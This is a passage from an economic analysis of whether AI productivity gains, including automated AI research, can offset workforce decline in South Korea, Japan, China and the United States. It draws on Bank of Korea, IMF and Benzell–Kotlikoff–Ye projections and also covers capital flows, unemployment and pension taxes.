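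Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR found. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and an index of such tasks may rise quickly while harder kinds of research improve slowly. The speed-up may have begun before METR arrived. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

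Anthropic has also tested whether Claude, its AI model, can choose the next step in a research project. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This matters more for the table than the amount of code Claude writes, because choosing the next step is one of the tasks that would otherwise be left to people. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the points chosen may not be typical.

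The volume of code is a poor measure of the speed of research, because programmers also have to decide what to write and check whether it works. If deciding and checking took half their time and AI could not speed them up, programmers would finish only twice as many projects even if AI wrote all the code instantly. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's figures, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

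Progress in AI has become more expensive. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes a chart, posted by the policy researcher Seb Krier, in which an index tracked by METR rose by 6.58 points per $1 billion of AI spending in 2024 but by only 0.76 points per $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a drop of almost 90%. Some of that money pays for serving customers instead of research, so the drop overstates how much harder AI progress has become. It still fits the assumption that ideas get harder to find, and it means that AI has to continually speed up research just to keep progress steady.

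### Beyond software

Software development is unusually easy to automate. A program often passes or fails its tests within seconds, so an AI agent can try thousands of versions in a day. Mathematics is similar, because a computer can check a formal proof. Most ideas that raise output in other fields have to work in a factory, on a farm or in a patient's body, where they take longer to test.

Benjamin Jones and his co-authors estimate that if AI did all research work that needs no physical activity, research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, EconoTimes reports. With the elasticity of 0.5 used in the table, a 15-fold rise implies that AI does about three-quarters of the tasks, and a three- or fourfold rise implies that it does 40 to 50 per cent. Wide use of current AI could double research output in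 some fields.

These are estimates of what AI could do, and nobody has yet measured gains of this size across a whole scientific field. About 40 per cent of researchers who already use AI expect models to carry out entire projects without human direction by 2030. Most do not, even though active users of a technology tend to be optimistic about it.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, doubts that AI speeds up the steps that hold biomedical research back. AI can search the literature, suggest hypotheses and analyse data. But a grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, if it succeeds, recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and AI does not make cells grow faster.

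Some of these obstacles delay research without limiting it. A five-year trial delays its result by five years, but a country can run many trials at once, and better choices about which drugs to test would raise the number that succeed. After the delay, more new drugs could arrive each year. Grant committees could choose to change their procedures. Physical work is a firmer limit, because each additional trial needs more nurses to treat participants and more technicians to process samples.

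Nurses are among the workers in shortest supply in ageing countries. A laboratory can replace a programmer with software bought from abroad, but a hospital that cannot staff its wards will struggle to spare nurses for a trial of a new dementia drug. These countries can import the results of trials run elsewhere, as they import other ideas, until the countries that run the trials are short of nurses too.

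## Projections that combine ageing and AI in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States

Before 2050, having fewer researchers reduces an ageing country's output only slightly. Output depends mostly on how many workers the country loses and how much AI raises the output of those who remain. Economists have begun to include both in the same projections. South Korea is losing workers faster than almost any other country, and Japan has been losing them the longest. China will lose the most people, while the population of the United States should still grow if immigration continues.

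### South Korea: from 16.5 per cent to 5.9

The main Korean estimate comes from *Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by staff of the Bank of Korea and the IMF. They first calculated what ageing alone would do to output between 2023 and 2050. They used United Nations population projections, held labour force participation rates constant for each age and sex, and allowed for older people working part-time more often. Output falls by 16.5 per cent, which, with a labour share of 0.517, implies a fall of about 29 per cent in labour.

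A fall of 16.5 per cent over 27 years is 0.67 per cent a year, and a summary of the IMF's report on South Korea, posted on Voronoi (2025), gives the same yearly loss of potential growth. The economist Jong-Wha Lee, in slides for the Japanese research institute RIETI, projects a similar loss, with the working-age population shrinking by 1.4 per cent a year and reducing growth by 0.8 percentage points.

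Chang and colleagues estimated the gain from AI with a model in which AI can replace workers in some tasks, complement them in others, and raise productivity in general. The table shows their scenarios, and its last column combines each gain with the loss from ageing.

| Effects of AI included | TFP gain | Output gain | Output in 2050 compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | −16.5% |
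| Replaces workers, raises general productivity | 2.1% | 4.2% | −13.0% |
| Replaces workers, complements others | 1.1% | 8.4% | −9.5% |
| All three | 3.2% | 12.6% | −5.9% |

AI adds its 12.6 per cent to an economy that ageing has already shrunk by 16.5 per cent, so the combined result is 0.835 × 1.126 = 0.94, a loss of about 6 per cent rather than the 3.9 per cent that subtraction would give. Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption, Which Jobs Become 'Winners'?* gives the loss as 5.9 per cent, and the difference is probably due to rounding. AI therefore recovers a little under two-thirds of the loss from ageing in the best scenario and about a fifth in the worst.

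These figures leave out all productivity growth that does not come from AI, so they are not forecasts of South Korea's GDP in 2050. The Bank of Korea estimates that potential growth was about 2 per cent a year in 2024–26 and could fall below 1 per cent in the 2040s, according to Asia Business Daily's *Potential Growth Rate Expected to Plunge to Low to Mid 1% Range*. In an earlier projection by the bank's Cho Tae-hyung, growth turns negative in the 2040s if productivity does not improve. On the bank's more recent figures, the economy would still be larger in 2050 than today, and AI would increase it further.

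The evidence that Korean firms are getting these gains is weak. Chang and colleagues compared firms between 2017 and 2022 and found no significant effect of AI on productivity overall, though large and long-established firms did benefit. Those data almost entirely predate generative AI, and only 4.3 per cent of firms used any AI in 2022.

### Japan: what a country can offset without AI

Japan's population aged 15 to 64 peaked in the mid-1990s, so most of its decline came before firms had generative AI. The table compares Japan with the United States from 1998 to 2019. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao calculated the growth rates in the last row. The figures in the other rows are approximate and combine those rates with official population counts.

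| Change, 1998–2019 | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Population aged 15 to 64 | −14% | +18% |
| Total GDP | +14% | +53% |
| GDP per head | +14% | +28% |
| GDP per working-age adult | +31.9% | +29.5% |

Ordinary progress raised output per working-age adult in Japan by about 1.3 per cent a year, which more than offset a fall of about 0.7 per cent a year in the number of those adults, so total GDP grew by about 0.6 per cent a year. If the number of working-age adults had stayed the same and each had produced as much, GDP would have grown by about 32 per cent in total instead of 14. GDP per head rose much more slowly than in the United States because fewer working-age adults were supporting a total population that had hardly changed.

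Part of Japan's gain per adult came from more women taking jobs and more people working past 64, which cannot go on indefinitely.

Japan is also an easier case than South Korea. If South Korea's working-age population shrinks by 1.4 per cent a year and its output per adult grows at Japan's rate, total GDP will stop growing. South Korea would need faster productivity growth, from AI or another source, just to match Japan's GDP growth.

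### China and the United States: why the leader gains

*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) simulates the world economy to 2100. Its model groups more than 150 countries into 17 regions. People in each region work, save, retire and pay taxes, and investors can move capital freely between regions. Under the UN's 2024 projections, China's population aged 25 to 54 falls from 660 million in 2017 to 459 million in 2050 and 170 million in 2100. Over the same period, the number of people in that age group in the United States grows from 133 million to 147 million.

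Every year, each region chooses between its 2017 technology and a newer one that uses more capital and less labour. The newer technology improves until 2050. In the business-as-usual scenario, the newer technology raises the capital share of US output from 34 per cent in 2017 to 37 per cent in 2050, the same pace as in recent decades. The share reaches 44 per cent in the "accelerating" scenario and 60 per cent in the "transformative" one.

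A region adopts the newer technology only if it produces more that way, which depends on wages and the cost of capital. Suppose a machine costs $200,000, loses a tenth of its value each year and replaces one worker. It costs $26,000 a year at an interest rate of 3 per cent and $34,000 at 7 per cent. Firms would buy it at both rates if workers earn $60,000 a year, but would not buy it if workers earn $15,000. If workers earn $30,000, firms would buy it at 3 per cent but wait at 7 per cent.

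In the simulation, the United States is like the country with $60,000 wages. It has the highest productivity and expensive labour, so it adopts the newer technology at once. Chinese wages start at 20 per cent of the American level, adjusted for workers' skills and hours. In the transformative scenario, heavy investment by rich countries pushes the world interest rate in 2050 to 7.4 per cent instead of 2.8 per cent, which makes machines more expensive everywhere. China therefore delays adoption until its wages have risen enough to justify the cost, and the delay is longer if the new technology needs more capital.

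| Scenario | Year China adopts | US share of world GDP, 2050 and 2100 | China's share, 2050 and 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2024 | 14.3%, 14.4% | 19.2%, 14.9% |
| Accelerating | 2037 | 16.8%, 16.7% | 18.8%, 16.0% |
| Transformative | 2042 | 26.7%, 25.3% | 15.6%, 16.9% |

In the first scenario, China's economy remains larger than that of the United States throughout the century, though the gap is tiny by 2100. In the accelerating scenario, the United States overtakes China by 2100, and in the transformative scenario it is far ahead by 2050.

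Most of the American gain comes from attracting capital. Benzell and colleagues assume, from research on French factories, that a one-point rise in the capital share directly raises output by 0.3 per cent. A rise of 26 points would add about 8 per cent to output if the amounts of capital and labour stayed the same. In the transformative scenario, US GDP in 2050 is 90 per cent higher than under business as usual, because a technology that makes good use of machines attracts investment from around the world. American output rises by $41.5 trillion but world output by only $6.4 trillion, so the rest of the world produces $35 trillion less than it otherwise would. By 2100, world output is 22.7 per cent higher than under business as usual.

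In projections by Benzell and colleagues, transformative AI offsets only part of the output China loses to low birth rates. Replacing the UN's 2017 population projections with the 2024 ones, which assume far fewer Chinese births, lowers China's GDP in 2100 from $218 trillion to $115 trillion. Transformative AI raises it to $160 trillion, recovering a little over 40 per cent of the loss. The newer population projections also lower world output, from $852 trillion to $768 trillion, but AI raises it to $942 trillion.

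Even at $115 trillion, China's GDP would be almost six times its 2017 level, with about a quarter as many people aged 25 to 54. Most of this offset comes from assuming that Chinese productivity catches up with the American level of 2017, with or without faster automation. The model also assumes the same productivity growth whatever happens to population, so it leaves out any loss from having fewer researchers. Its baseline seems too optimistic for other Asian countries as well. In it, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong together grow by 2.9 per cent a year from 2017 to 2050, more than four times Japan's rate between 1998 and 2019.

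The adoption rule is also crude because it assumes a whole region switches at once, whereas a car factory in Shanghai may automate decades before a farm in Gansu. Chinese factories already install about half of the world's new industrial robots each year, which is hard to reconcile with the projection that low wages will delay China's switch until 2042.

The American result also depends on immigration. In the simulation, net immigration is 1.3 million people a year in 2050, close to CBO's long-run forecast. If net immigration had stopped in 2025, US GDP would be 12 per cent lower in 2050 and 39 per cent lower in 2100, and the US share of world output in 2100 would be 9.2 per cent instead of 14.4. Benzell and colleagues ran this test only under business as usual. The loss in 2050 is small compared with the gain from transformative AI, but it is two-thirds the size of the 18 per cent gain from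 accelerating AI.

### The IMF's claim for Asia

An IMF book on Asia's economy, published in October 2026, projects that the workforces of China, Japan, South Korea and similar countries could shrink by almost a quarter by 2050. At the launch, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva said that AI could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year to growth in advanced Asian economies, enough to "more than offset the demographic pressure" (AsiaOne, *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem*, 2026). Times of Oman's *AI could add up to 1 percentage point to Asia's growth annually* (2026) reported in September that the IMF's range for Asia as a whole is 0.2 to 1 point.

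Losing 25 per cent of workers over 24 years is a decline of about 1.2 per cent a year. With a labour share of 0.6, this directly reduces output growth by about 0.7 points a year, which is within the range of estimated gains from AI in advanced economies. Georgieva's claim therefore holds only in the upper part of that range. If capital shrinks too, the loss rises to 1.2 points a year, more than the highest estimate. Both losses exceed the gain in the best Korean scenario, in which AI adds 12.6 per cent to output over 27 years, or about 0.44 per cent a year.

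In *Harnessing the Synergy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Human Capital Restructuring*, a report for a research centre run by Asian central banks, Lee and McKibbin (2026) argue that ageing does not by itself lower living standards, and that countries can substantially cushion its effect on growth by adopting AI widely and training people throughout their lives. Several country chapters use G-Cubed, a model of trade and investment between countries and industries. The Korean chapter compares the effects of AI-driven productivity gains in South Korea with the effects of such gains in the United States. The Malaysian chapter simulates ageing and AI separately and together, and adds a scenario in which Malaysia adopts AI late. These comparisons matter because productivity gains abroad can draw investment away from an ageing country, as they do from China in the simulations of Benzell and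 colleagues.

### Which assumptions matter most

Chang and colleagues give no dates for the gain from AI and in effect assume that all of it arrives by 2050. Benzell and colleagues' transformative scenario starts in 2018. If the US capital share had risen steadily since then, it would be about 41 per cent in 2026, but AI has barely affected the economy as a whole so far, so the gain would have to come later and faster. The IMF's range requires growth to stay higher for 24 years, whereas most estimates of AI's effect cover about ten. Krishna Srinivasan, who directs the IMF's Asia and Pacific department, said that reforms to skills and productivity could bring adoption forward by a decade or more. If AI adds 0.75 percentage points a year to growth, a ten-year delay would lower GDP by about 7 per cent.

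The treatment of capital differs even more. In the Korean study, AI raises output by much more than it raises TFP, and in growth accounting the difference has to come mainly from extra capital. But the 16.5 per cent loss from ageing leaves out the fall in investment when firms have fewer workers. The omission matters because capital provided 1.8 of the 3.3 percentage points of South Korea's yearly growth in 2010–19, according to Lee's slides. If 5 per cent of capital wears out each year and the country invests a steady share of its output, the loss from ageing by 2050 is about 20 per cent. Capital falls sooner if investors can move their money abroad. In Benzell and colleagues' model, capital leaves a region that is short of workers until each remaining worker has about as much as before, so output falls as much as labour does, by 29 per cent.

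Free movement of capital thus hurts an ageing country that cannot make good use of new machines and helps one that can. By 2100, under business as usual, the United States uses $647 trillion of capital but its residents own only $297 trillion, while China uses $714 trillion and its residents own $1,046 trillion. If each country had to rely on its own savings, US output would be roughly 25 per cent lower and Chinese output 17 per cent higher. China limits how much money its residents can take abroad, and both governments restrict investment in each other's technology industries, so actual output will probably fall between the levels projected with free movement of capital and with none.

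Capital that moves abroad still earns income for its owners. Under business as usual, China has 14.9 per cent of world output in 2100 but 15.6 per cent of world income, and the United States has 14.4 per cent of output but 13.6 per cent of income.

Whether workers whom AI replaces find other jobs matters most where wages are still a large part of output. Benzell and colleagues assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it. Chang and colleagues estimate that AI could largely take over the jobs of about 27 per cent of South Korean workers. Older people who lose such jobs rarely find similar ones, and only a quarter found work within a year in occupations with little exposure to AI. Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder... 200,000 Jobs Lost Over Three Years* reports a Bank of Korea finding that jobs held by young people fell by 200,000 over three years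 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of people in their fifties rose in those occupations. AI would not ease the country's shortage of young workers if it left some of them without work.

Workers may not use the time AI saves them to produce more. Bank of Korea economists estimated that generative AI saves its users about 1.5 hours a week. Using all that time to produce more could have added about one percentage point to GDP between late 2022 and mid-2025, as Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch* reports. But the economists found that the time saved had not raised productivity, according to Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output*, which describes their June 2026 study.

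The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in each projection. The new results are rough calculations from the published figures, and the IMF row assumes a labour share of 0.6.

| Projection | Changed assumption | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, output in 2050 compared with 2023 | AI does not complement workers | −6% | −13% |
| | Half of the AI gain arrives by 2050 | −6% | −11% |
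| | Ordinary capital shrinks as fast as labour | −6% | −21% |
| | A quarter of workers in replaceable jobs never work again | −6% | −9% |
| United States, GDP gain by 2050 from transformative AI | Accelerating instead of transformative AI | +90% | +18% |
| | A tenth of workers find no work | +90% | +82% |
| China's GDP as a multiple of US GDP in 2100, business as usual | No capital crosses borders | 1.04 | 1.6 |
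| Advanced Asia, output in 2050 if AI adds 1 point a year | The gain lasts ten years instead of 24 | +7% | −7% |

South Korea's result depends most on what happens to capital, while the American gain depends most on how fast automation advances. The ranking of China and the United States in 2100 depends on whether capital can cross borders. The IMF's claim depends on how long the gain from AI lasts. Unemployment changes American output little in the transformative scenario because labour earns only 40 per cent of income by then.

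### Pensions and payroll taxes

AI can restore a country's GDP without restoring the finances of its pension system. In many countries, workers pay for current pensions through a tax on their wages. Suppose GDP is 100, wages are 60 and pensions cost 12, so the tax takes 20 per cent of wages. The number of pensioners then rises by half and the workforce shrinks, but AI returns GDP to 100. If pensions keep pace with average incomes, they now cost 18, and the tax has to rise to 30 per cent. If AI also shifts income to the owners of capital and wages fall to 45, the tax has to rise to 40 per cent.

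In Benzell and colleagues' model, the US payroll tax that pays for pensions rises from 13.6 per cent of covered wages in 2017 to 28.2 per cent in 2100 under business as usual, and to 37.5 per cent with transformative AI. Yet total taxes on people's incomes and spending fall from 47.0 to 25.9 per cent of income, because AI makes the country much richer. Western Europe, and China before it adopts the new technology, reach the model's limit of 45 per cent and have to cut pensions. In South Korea, the Bank of Korea expects pensions and medical care to cost about 20 per cent of GDP by 2050, according to Asia Business Daily's *Trend Number of Employed Persons to Decline from 2032*.

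Governments could tax capital or consumption instead, as Benzell and colleagues recommend. However, if capital moves freely, a country that taxes it more than others do will lose some of the investment that AI brings. A consumption tax is harder to avoid, but retired people pay it too, so it works partly as a pension cut.

Governments can also let pensions rise more slowly than incomes. Official projections from 2017 already assumed this in many countries. With those smaller pensions, the payroll tax in 2050 is 26.9 per cent instead of 40.1 per cent in Western Europe, and 22.2 per cent instead of 34.5 per cent in the group that includes Japan and South Korea. World GDP is also about 2 per cent higher, because lower taxes encourage people to work and save.
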